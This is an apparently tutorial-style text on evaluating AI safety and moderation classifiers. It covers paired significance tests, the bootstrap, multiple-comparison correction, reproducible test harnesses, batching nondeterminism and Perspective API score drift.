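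In Young's guard-model results, Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was 85.3% (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and WildGuard's was 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, and an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.07, but McNemar's test, which is paired, gave one below 0.001. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to call two classifiers equally accurate when both were tested on the same prompts.

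McNemar's test on accuracy counts misses and false alarms together. Suppose half of the 1,000 items above are benign. Among those, only A is right on 38 and only B is right on 2. Among the harmful items, only A is right on 2 and only B is right on 18. A's FPR is then 7.2 points lower than B's, but its TPR is also 3.2 points lower, so A may just have a higher threshold for flagging. Testers should run the test separately on benign and harmful items.

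A tiny p-value rules out chance as the explanation for a difference, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a classifier called Mamba-GPU correctly classified 554 items in one test set that WildGuard got wrong, while WildGuard correctly classified 83 that Mamba-GPU got wrong. Chance cannot explain that gap, but a mismatch between WildGuard's policy and the test labels could.

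### The bootstrap

McNemar's test doesn't work for F1 or AUROC, which are not averages over single items. The bootstrap works for nearly any metric. It estimates how much a result would vary if the tester collected similar test sets again and again:

1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric for both classifiers on this same draw, and take the difference.
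3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

On small test sets, the bootstrap has the same weakness as the usual interval. If a classifier flags none of 50 benign items, it flags none in every resample, so the interval for its false positive rate runs from 0 to 0. In simulations with up to 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should. They instead add 1 to each cell of the confusion matrix, use the resulting counts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and draw 2,000 sets of cell proportions from it. They then compute F1 for each set and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

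#### Items that belong together

Both McNemar's test and the basic bootstrap assume that items are independent. Prompts that share a template, an underlying request or an attack method violate this assumption, because a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others.

Suppose the 40 items that only A got right are variants of four templates, ten from each, and the 20 that only B got right are variants of two other templates, also ten from each. An exact test that counts templates, four for A and two for B, gives a p-value of 0.69, compared with about 0.01 when we counted items.

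The fix is to resample whole groups in step 1. The tester draws templates, requests or attack families and includes every item from each one drawn. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well language models detect social engineering, resamples 20 scenario families with all their variants and uses the same draws for every model. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) resamples whole task runs for a probe that detects prompt injections, because the steps within a run are related.

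The tester should resample requests if the claim is about new requests inside known jailbreaks, and attack families if it is about unfamiliar jailbreak methods. In the second case, a test with twelve families has only twelve independent observations, however many prompts it contains.

The design effect estimates how much grouping costs. With m items per group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

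1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on math problems generated from templates, where the correlation between variants of the same template (ρ) was about 0.74. With ten variants per template, the variance of the score is 7.7 times what it would be with independent problems, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

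Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, which is still too low because ten groups are too few to estimate how much groups differ. On a programming benchmark with problems from only two sources, the figure was 53%. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ on separate pilot data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. But the programming tasks had a typical ρ of only 0.03, so moderation testers should measure ρ on their own kind of data before assuming they need much wider intervals.

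The bootstrap also leaves out variation in the classifier itself, such as the large differences across random seeds in Tehabsim and colleagues' study. Testers have to measure this variation with repeated runs.

### Comparing many slices

If a tester compares eight slices with the background and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸, if the tests are independent). Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%:

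1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large. It and all later ones are not significant.

If eight slices have p-values of 0.004, 0.008, 0.02 and five larger ones, Holm's correction finds only the first significant. It is below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, while the second is above 0.05/7, or 0.0071. The 0.02 would be significant on its own but isn't here. Young used the Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and finds at least as many real gaps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

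Researchers disagree about which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas includes every comparison made, even unreported ones. In a reanalysis of nine language models on a knowledge test, this meant correcting for all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant. The guardrail study *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) instead corrects within groups of related tests, because pooling unrelated questions would hide real effects. Of its 54 comparisons, 24 remained significant. Separate groups are reasonable if the researchers define them before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could choose groups that keep a preferred result significant.

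Some audits have too many overlapping subgroups to list as separate tests, such as every combination of age, sex and race. Cherian and Candès developed a method for such cases in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023). They used it to search data on criminal defendants for groups whose FPR was at least 5% above average, and it flagged nearly every group of defendants under age 25.

### An audit of a TikTok video classifier

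An audit from November 2026 had few benign items in its smallest groups. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested a rebuilt version of MTikGuard, a research classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. It is not TikTok's own system. The classifier reads video frames along with a text made up of transcribed speech and on-screen words. The researchers divided the 790 test clips by detected language:

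| Language | All clips | Benign clips | False positives | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6% to 16% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3% to 20% |
| Not identified | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |

The largest gap in false positive rate, 7.97 points, is between English clips (46 benign) and clips with no identified language (12 benign). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts from two separate groups, gave a p-value of 0.59 for this gap. The researchers counted a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and significant after Holm's correction. None of the six pairwise comparisons, three for false positives and three for misses, was significant even before correction.

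The researchers estimate that the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a real gap of the observed size, so this result is not evidence of equal treatment. Even without a correction, p would have fallen below 0.05 only if four of the 12 clips with no identified language had been false positives. The same counts give a 95% interval for the gap of about −9 to +37 points. Detecting a gap this large with 80% power would take about 270 benign clips in each group.

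#### Earlier stages of the same classifier

Subasi and Chudziak also looked for differences before the final decision, where they could use all 790 clips. MTikGuard cuts each clip's text after 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the median English clip, a significant difference (p = 0.042 after Holm's correction).

The researchers attribute this to the way the classifier splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more word pieces per character. That difference seems too small to be the whole cause. A clip that keeps 57% of its text has about 111 word pieces, and one that keeps 76% has about 84, so the median Vietnamese text has about a third more word pieces, probably mostly because the texts themselves are longer. The researchers describe the amount of text as the same in both languages because the difference was not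 significant (p = 0.18), but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the amounts are equal here either.

They also trained a probe to predict a clip's language group from the classifier's internal representation of the text. It had an average F1 of 0.71 across the groups, compared with 0.30 by chance, while a probe on the video representation did no better than chance. We would expect a representation of text to reveal its language, so the text probe's result is weak evidence of unfairness.

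The finding about the text cap is more useful because a developer can easily change the cap. The researchers did not retrain the classifier with a higher cap, so it is unknown whether the cap affects decisions. Removing the speech or the on-screen text barely changed the FPR gap, but the test had too few benign clips to detect a modest effect.

### What to decide before testing

Testers who look through dozens of slices and then test the most striking gap will often find a significant result by chance. So they should write down beforehand which slices, metrics and comparison groups they will test, and which items they will resample together. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, keeps six preregistered comparisons in one Holm-corrected group and labels any others supplemental. An unexpected gap is still worth reporting, but testers should confirm it on new items.

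The plan should also state how large a gap would matter. With 100,000 benign items per group, a difference between FPRs of 5.0% and 5.3% would be statistically significant, but few platforms would change a classifier because of it. A gap of 1 percentage point, however, means 10,000 extra false alarms per million benign posts.

Singh and colleagues test whether the gap exceeds a tolerated amount. The sample size formula subtracts this tolerance from the expected gap before squaring, which raises the required sample. If the false positive rates are 5% and 10% and the tester tolerates a 2-point gap, each group needs about 1,200 benign items instead of 432.

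To show that two groups get similar treatment, Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the hypotheses. The tester assumes that the gap is too large and looks for enough evidence to reject that assumption. If both groups have a true FPR of 10%, the tester needs about 565 benign items per group to rule out that one group's rate is 5 or more percentage points higher than the other's.

The difference matters if the whole interval for the gap is above the tolerated gap, and the groups are close enough if the whole interval lies within the tolerance in both directions. The interval for MTikGuard's largest gap extends well beyond 5 points on both sides of zero, so the result is inconclusive.

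## Building a test harness that others can rerun

Confidence intervals can account for chance in the selection of test items, but not for differences in run settings. Two teams can test the same classifier on the same items and get different results because they used different prompt templates, parsers or batch sizes. The harness is the code and settings that feed items to classifiers, read their outputs and compute the metrics. Others can reproduce a result only if the harness fixes or records every setting that affects it.

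### From item list to report

A harness has seven parts:

- The item list gives each item an identifier, a label, its slices and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes even one character.
- An adapter puts each item into the form that one classifier expects and sends it.
- A parser turns the classifier's output into a verdict, a score or an error status.
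- The score store keeps the raw output and the parsed result for every item.
- The threshold step applies a threshold chosen on the calibration set.
- The metric step computes the metrics, on all items and on each slice.
- The report gives the results along with the settings that produced them.

The main loop looks like this:

```
items = load(item_list)              # id, text, label, slices, split
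check_hashes(items)

for c in classifiers:                # inference runs once
    for batch in fixed_batches(items):
        for item, raw in c.run(batch):
            status, verdict, score = c.parse(raw)
            store.save(c, item.id, raw, status, verdict, score)

for c in classifiers:                # everything else reads the store
    t = choose_threshold(store.get(c, "calibration"))
    flags = apply_threshold(store.get(c, "test"), t)
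    for s in slices:
        report.add(c, s, metrics(flags, labels, s))
```

To try another threshold, metric or slice, a tester repeats only the second loop. This takes almost no compute, and it ensures that all the published numbers come from the same run. A second run on a hosted service might use a different model, because providers can change models without notice.

The store should keep unrounded scores, because rounding can create ties. Some guard models produce many tied scores anyway. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. At a false-positive rate limit of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

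Testers don't have to write all of this themselves. Mozilla.ai's *any-guardrail* provides a common interface to many guard models, so each model doesn't need its own adapter. Virtue-Research's *guard-eval-harness*, from the security company Virtue AI, covers the whole sequence. Each run saves the exact configuration, every item's prediction and the metrics in a folder, and one command compares two runs.

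### GuardBench

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is the best-known harness for guard models. It includes 35 safety datasets, selected from over 100, and adds five new ones: machine translations of existing prompts into four languages, and a set of 22,180 model-written replies. It excludes datasets labelled by automatic tools such as Perspective API. It also excludes jailbreak text, so it tests moderation classifiers and not jailbreak detectors. All labels are reduced to safe or unsafe because the datasets' harm categories didn't match.

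The library downloads each dataset from its original source and converts it to a common format. To test a new classifier, the user therefore writes one function instead of 40 data loaders. The library calls this function with batches of conversations. According to Bassani's *GuardBench* page on the Python Package Index, the function in version 1.0.0 returns the probability that each conversation is unsafe. The library then saves the outcomes and builds comparison tables.

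GuardBench leaves the prompt template, decoding settings and text truncation to the user's function, so two teams can test the same model differently unless they share the function along with the weights, as Bassani and Sanchez suggest. It also downloads datasets from their original sources, where the maintainers may have changed them since the last run. The package index lists hashes for the library's files but not for the datasets, so a tester should hash the items after the first download.

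In 2024, Bassani and Sanchez compared 13 models, including one general-purpose model under two policies. MD-Judge, a guard model built on Mistral 7B, did best on conversations. On prompts, it did about as well as Llama Guard Defensive, a version of Llama Guard trained on a strict policy. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 0.86 on English prompts to between 0.66 and 0.72 on translated ones, while Llama Guard Defensive's fell only from 0.85 to between 0.82 and 0.83. The Detoxify models, which were trained on online comments, caught at most 3% of HarmBench's requests.

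Nineteen of the 40 datasets contain only harmful items, so Bassani and Sanchez could measure only recall on them. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from good results on such datasets. The models they compared are now old, but anyone who uses the same datasets will face the same limitation.

GuardBench also has a public leaderboard. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's own Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. The leaderboard was still running in March 2026, but the file history of AmenRa's *guardbench-leaderboard* shows no changes in about the previous eight months, so it is better treated as a record of earlier models than as a current ranking.

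### Prompt templates and policy text

Young tested how much a guard model's template matters by running five models on all 1,445 prompts, with seven templates each. Six of the templates came from guard models, and the other was a minimal generic template.

| Guard model | Accuracy with own template | Best of seven | Worst of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
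| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.2% | 62.4% | 59.1% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.4% | 61.1% | 54.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.2% | 69.3% | 48.6% |

None of the five classifiers did best with its own template, and two did worst with it. Most of these differences are a point or two and could be chance, but ShieldGemma's range of 20.7 points is far too large to be chance. The template can also reverse a ranking. ShieldGemma 2B beats Llama Guard 3 1B by 3 points when each uses its own template, but loses by almost 11 when both use the generic one.

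For a main result, each model's own template is the better choice, since most users will run the model that way. A shared template favors models that tolerate unfamiliar formats, even though every model gets the same text. A tester who reports the best of seven templates has tuned on the test set, unless they chose the template using separate data.

The wording of the policy also affects results. Bassani and Sanchez replaced the policy they had given Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with the one MD-Judge uses, which covers much of the same content in different words. With the new policy, Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.42 to 0.67, and its recall on a small set of controversial instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.88. It also beat MD-Judge, which is the same model with extra safety training, on 20 of the 40 datasets, though ten of those wins were on datasets with only harmful items,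 where flagging more always helps. On the conversations in HarmfulQA, Mistral's F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.43.

The record should therefore contain the template and policy word for word. It should also give the answer options and their order, which Hu tested separately in *Safety-Flag*.

Decoding settings control how a model picks each word of its answer. Young ran each prompt once, with sampling on and a temperature of 0.1. This leaves a little randomness, which turning sampling off would remove. Young also capped answers at 128 tokens, which is plenty for a one-word verdict but could cut off a model that reasons first.

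Harnesses also limit input length, and a classifier can't flag anything in the text that was cut. The limit can affect some languages more than others, as MTikGuard's 64-token limit did. The record should state the limit, which end of the text the harness cuts, and how many items in each slice it shortened.

### Answers that the parser cannot read

Guard models sometimes produce neither "safe" nor "unsafe". In Young's template test, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron Safety 8B's outputs had no readable verdict. In the main test, Nemotron answered the prompt as a chatbot would in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. A general-purpose model can also refuse to classify a harmful text.

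How a harness scores these outputs can change a result more than most differences between classifiers. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts, and Young reports that it allowed 12.5%. The other 37.6% presumably had no readable verdict. It allowed 65.7% of benign prompts and flagged 25.7%, leaving 8.6% in neither group. The table shows the error rates under three possible scoring rules.

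| An unreadable answer counts as | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 50% | 26% |
| A flag | 88% | 34% |
| Nothing (the item is left out) | 80% | 28% |

Young's accuracy figures appear to count unreadable answers as errors on both harmful and benign prompts. No product can behave that way, because it must either block a message or let it through. The test should treat unreadable answers as the product does. If the product blocks a message whenever the classifier fails, the test should count an unreadable answer as a flag. Excluding these answers is the worst option here, because it hides a failure that affects far more harmful prompts than benign ones.

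The parser should accept only the exact formats that a classifier is supposed to produce. Young's parser also searched for keywords that suggest a refusal or permission, which is risky because a word like "safe" may appear by chance in a long reply. Any other result should get its own status in the store, such as "unreadable", "refused" or "timed out". Readers can then apply a different rule to these cases without rerunning anything.

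### Batching and numerical precision

A language model can give different answers in two runs, even with identical prompts and no sampling. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a sum. Harnesses usually send items in batches, and in GPU software the order of additions depends partly on the shape of the batch. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a change in the last digits can change which one the model outputs.

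Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes the output of a small Qwen model. They compared the model's top choice at 32,640 positions when each text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The choice never changed with 32-bit numbers, but it changed 45 times with float16 and 320 times (1%) with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits than float16. Running each text alone twice produced no changes, so batching caused the differences.

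In their measurements with bfloat16, batching shifted the gap between the top two logits by at most 0.375 in 99.9% of cases. For a guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", a gap of 0.375 means probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41. If the guard behaved like this Qwen model, batching would almost never change a verdict with a score outside the range 0.41 to 0.59. With float16, the range would be only about 0.49 to 0.51.

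The effect of batching depended on text length and batch size. With 512-token texts, batching had no effect. With 384-token texts, it had no effect in batches of 32 but shifted the gap at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who checks only one length and batch size could wrongly conclude that batching is harmless.

Longer answers give small changes more chances to matter. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would differ somewhere 95% of the time. This fits what researchers find:

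- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared a reasoning model's answers to math problems across different hardware and software configurations. Over 90% of answers differed somewhere with bfloat16, and 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.
- Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of prompts got different outputs, although repeated runs in one format were identical.

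A model's output text can change without changing its verdict. On one programming benchmark, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of a model's answers were identical in the two formats, but 98% had the same test result. On math problems, though, the same model's answers switched between right and wrong on 19% of prompts. A guard model that reasons at length before its verdict is therefore more likely to change that verdict between formats than one that writes a single word.

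The closest evidence on safety labels concerns whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels for three small models. A manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had mislabeled. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, so a tester can't assume it is negligible for a new model.

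Other studies found larger effects. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), verdicts matched the 32-bit verdicts only 88.4% of the time with bfloat16 and 89.6% with float16. Each verdict covered a whole episode, which probably gave small differences more time to grow. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that running the items in a different order changed one model's labels on 7 responses at float16 and on 50 with 8-bit weights.

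None of these rates was measured on guard models' verdicts, so testers should measure their own. They can run a few hundred items one at a time, twice, and then run them in the batches used for the test. A few changed verdicts hardly affect accuracy on 1,445 prompts, but they matter far more at a low FPR, where the result depends on a handful of false alarms.

If the changes are too frequent, 32-bit numbers usually help, but they take roughly twice the memory and computation. Some software can also make results independent of the batch. Kadadekar reran 55 items whose labels had changed earlier. The label changed again on 22 of them with standard settings and on none with the batch-invariant setting. Without either option, the harness should at least fix the item order, batch size and number format. Young loaded models in bfloat16 where possible and in float16 otherwise, so a rerun on different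 hardware might use another format without anyone noticing. GPU models, drivers and library versions can also change the results, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so the harness should record them too.

### Applying the threshold

Once the scores are stored, computing the FPR at a threshold should take only simple counting, but the published classifier DonkeyRail shows how this can go wrong. DonkeyRail flags an AI agent's reply if it closely resembles text the agent has retrieved, which can be a sign that a planted instruction is spreading. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) checked the published results for 21 DonkeyRail configurations.

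DonkeyRail's code estimated the TPR and FPR at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between the ROC curve's points for the thresholds on either side. Counting the flags at 0.5 directly changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations, and changed at least one of the two rates in all 21.

The largest error Xiao describes was in a decision stump, a classifier that applies one yes/no test and so produces only two scores. Suppose the scores are 0.02 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.98, the stump flags 23 of 1,500 benign texts (1.5%). At 0.02, it flags all of them. No text scores between 0.02 and 0.98, so the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 is also 1.5%. Interpolation gives about 51% instead, because 0.5 is halfway between the two thresholds. The published figure was 50.0%.

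For a classifier that outputs many different scores, the error is usually small. The published FPR of DonkeyRail's main three-feature version was 2.2%, and the actual FPR was 1.9%. AUROC was unaffected. The code and test data were public, so Xiao could find the error and rebuild all 21 classifiers to within rounding error. Publishing per-item scores with the harness makes this kind of check much easier.

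#### What a common threshold of 0.5 favors

Many comparisons use a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier. A careful example is *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, in which da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3. They tested all of them on the same 6,361 items in four slices: one for development, one for the main result, one with adversarial wording and one with 600 harmless prompts. They also reported that another 441 items had labels outside their categories, instead of silently dropping them. Each result has a 95% interval from 1,000 bootstrap resamples with a fixed seed.

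They had a good reason not to tune thresholds. Their development slice contains no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds without any penalty for false alarms. A fixed threshold of 0.5 also prevents anyone from tuning in favor of a preferred model and is easy to reproduce.

However, a threshold of 0.5 gives each classifier a different operating point. DistilBERT caught 77% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 10.3%, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 74% at 4.8%. These figures don't show which would catch more at the same FPR. Using 0.5 for every classifier favors those whose training happens to put a good cutoff there and penalizes those that rank texts well but give low scores. The threshold has no effect on Llama Guard's written verdicts.

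Training choices can move scores past 0.5 without improving the ranking. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave harmful examples of rare categories up to 12 times the normal weight. In an ideal model, a weight of 12 multiplies the predicted odds by 12, so a text with a 1 in 13 chance of belonging to the category gets a score of 0.5. When they removed the weights from one small network, its recall fell from 49% to 26% and its FPR fell from 17% to 9%. They call the weighting the only decisive ingredient of their method. But lowering the thresholds of the unweighted network might have recovered much of that recall, and checking this requires the stored scores.

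The stored outputs would also help check their claim that the confidence intervals support a lower FPR for their best small model than for either version of Llama Guard 3. The intervals support this for the 1B version, but the small model's interval overlaps with that of the 8B version. The small model made 23 false alarms on the 600 harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 8B made 29. A McNemar test on the per-item results would show whether chance could explain the difference of six.

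It is best to report both the results at a threshold of 0.5 and the TPR at a matched FPR, which takes only another pass over the store. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues could have set aside half of their 600 harmless prompts for calibration, which would have been enough for an FPR budget of 5% but hardly for 1%.

A rerun also has to use the weights in the number format that produced the reported result. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' generative model had an average F1 across categories of 0.503 at full precision and 0.467 in the 8-bit version that they timed on an ordinary processor. They reported each score with the version that produced it. Combining the full-precision score with the 8-bit version's speed would be misleading, because neither version achieved both.

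### Releasing a harness without the text

Testers often can't publish their test items because some are harmful, some contain personal information, and some come from datasets whose licenses restrict copying or commercial use. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues recorded a license category for every item and published scripts that rebuild the data from public sources, so they didn't have to redistribute the text. Bassani and Sanchez share their new datasets only on request and only for research.

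In either case, the tester can still publish a file with one row per item:

| Field | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source dataset, its version and the item's identifier | Get the text from the original source |
| Hash of the text | Confirm that they have the same text |
| Label and slices | Recompute every metric, or change a label |
| Each classifier's status, verdict and score | Try other thresholds and rules for unreadable answers |

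Anyone can check the arithmetic, including the confidence intervals and paired tests, from this file alone. They need the text to rerun the classifiers or question a label. The file is therefore enough for only part of an audit of private items, and an outside reviewer has to check the rest.

Hashes and raw outputs can both leak what the tester meant to withhold. Anyone who guesses a short text can compute its hash and confirm that it is in the test set. A keyed hash prevents this because it also depends on a secret that the tester keeps. In its raw output, a guard model may quote the prompt while reasoning, or answer a harmful request as Nemotron did. The public file should therefore contain only the parsed results, while the tester keeps the raw outputs for reviewers.

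### Checklist for a run record

- Items: dataset versions, identifiers, hashes and licenses, and how many items the tester removed and why.
- Labels: the policy behind them and the rules that map them to "harmful" and "benign".
- Classifier: the exact version of the weights and their number format. For a hosted service, the dates of the run and any version name that the service returned.
- Prompt: the full template and policy text, with the answer options in order.
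- Input length: the limit, which end the harness cuts, and the number of shortened items in each slice.
- Decoding: temperature, sampling, random seed and maximum answer length.
- Computation: precision, batch size, item order, GPU, driver and library versions, and the number of verdicts that changed in a repeat run.
- Parser: its code version, the number of unreadable answers and refusals among harmful and benign items, and the rule for counting them.
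- Threshold: its value, the calibration data behind it, whether a score equal to it counts as a flag, and the realized FPR.
- Metrics: the code version, slice definitions, what the bootstrap resamples, the number of resamples and the seed.
- Stored outputs: where they are, who can get them, and a hash of the file.

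## Hosted classifiers that change or close

A tester can freeze a model they run on their own machine, but only the provider controls which version a hosted service uses. If the provider retrains the model, the same text can get a different score the next day, so a score from a hosted service is hard to interpret without its date.

Some services show users when a model changes. Wikimedia's ORES, a hosted classifier that estimated whether a Wikipedia edit was damaging, returned a version number with every score. In an example from Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016), the probability that one edit was not damaging rose from 0.71 under version 0.1.1 to 0.82 under version 0.1.2. Anyone who stored both responses could see that the model had changed, but Perspective API gives its users no version number.

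### How researchers came to depend on Perspective

Perspective was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw also published datasets, documentation and studies of the model's biases, which was unusual for a commercial provider. Once popular benchmarks relied on Perspective, other researchers had to use it to get comparable results.

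Hartmann and colleagues reviewed this research in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, first posted in April 2026 and later revised. They found 768 records in three databases and obtained the full text of 397 papers, of which 229 used or studied Perspective. They found another 12 by tracing datasets back to their original papers. Hartmann sorted all 241 by hand, mostly from short excerpts around each mention of the tool.

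| Role of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in tests of toxicity or hate speech classifiers | 83 |
| Grading language models' output, or screening prompts meant to provoke it | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering language models' training text | 29 |
| Subject of a critique | 18 |

In 140 of the papers (58%), Perspective was used as a working tool, so its errors passed into the results. The total number of papers is more reliable than the breakdown by category, because a language model used to check the labels matched Hartmann's on 97% of decisions about which papers to include but on only 80% of the categories. The total is also probably too low, because the researchers couldn't obtain 57 of the papers they looked for.

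### Rescoring the same texts

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and announced some updates in an online group, but said that it could not announce them all. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured how the retraining affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models to see whether they produce toxic continuations. The dataset's creators had scored all of it with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023.

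| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring at least 0.75 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

According to these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the figure in the paper's text is 49%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

The researchers also rescored stored output from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM measured the share of each model's continuations that Perspective counted as toxic. Its organizers had added models at different times, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring in April 2023 changed the share for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from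 10.7% to 9.0%. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because other models passed it.

HELM was only about six months old, so any benchmark that keeps adding systems could have the same problem. The ranking changes make the problem look somewhat larger than it was, though. The least toxic models barely moved, and many models in the middle of the table were only a few tenths of a point apart, so chance could have determined their order anyway.

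#### Mixing old and new scores

HELM reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, so Perspective's scores matter twice: once for sorting the prompts and again for judging the continuations. Researchers often kept the published prompt scores and scored only the new continuations. The results for text-curie-001 show why this is misleading:

| Version that scored the prompts | Version that scored the continuations | Toxic share after toxic prompts |
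|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 10.7% |
| Older | Newer | 9.0% |
| Newer | Newer | 12.8% |

The mixed result is lower than either consistent one. The newer version labels fewer continuations toxic, and the "toxic" group still includes prompts that this version labels non-toxic. Removing them leaves harsher prompts, which lead to more toxic continuations. The two consistent results aren't directly comparable either, because they cover different sets of prompts.

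Copying a competitor's old score causes a similar problem. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity score of 0.332. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output a few months after publication, the score was 0.236. A rival method that scored 0.28 on the newer version of Perspective would seem to beat UDDIA's published score, but it would lose if both were scored on that version.

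### Problems that a version number would not fix

Hartmann and colleagues also document problems unrelated to retraining. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and this limit was not in its published documentation. Jigsaw's published definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

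Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure other things, such as political incivility. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite compared the score with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, and the score's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. It was a poor measure of incivility, though it may still have been a reasonable measure of toxicity.

People outside Jigsaw could measure Perspective's biases, but they can't trace them to their causes without records of who labeled the training data and how. For instance, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective would flag about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

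#### When a classifier grades its own copies

The study's most important argument is that research using Perspective was circular. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, then graded the resulting models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labeled. Google and DeepMind also reported using Perspective to filter language models' training text.

A benchmark that uses Perspective's flags as labels can rank an exact copy of Perspective above a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose that, among the 1,000 messages from the first section, Perspective flagged 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 45 of the 900 benign ones. Measured against those flags, the copy has an F1 of 1. The perfect classifier flags only the 100 harmful messages, so it matches 80 of Perspective's flags, adds 20 and omits 45. Its F1 is 160/225, or 0.71.

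Filtering training text with Perspective can hide errors in a similar way. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes much of that dialect, and the model may become worse at understanding and writing it. A toxicity test that uses Perspective won't reveal this loss, because Perspective flags the dialect there too.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative. They show that researchers used Perspective at each stage, but don't measure how much it changed any particular model. Whatever the size of the effect, the remedy is for testers to grade classifiers against human labels that no classifier helped to produce.

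### What remains after the closure

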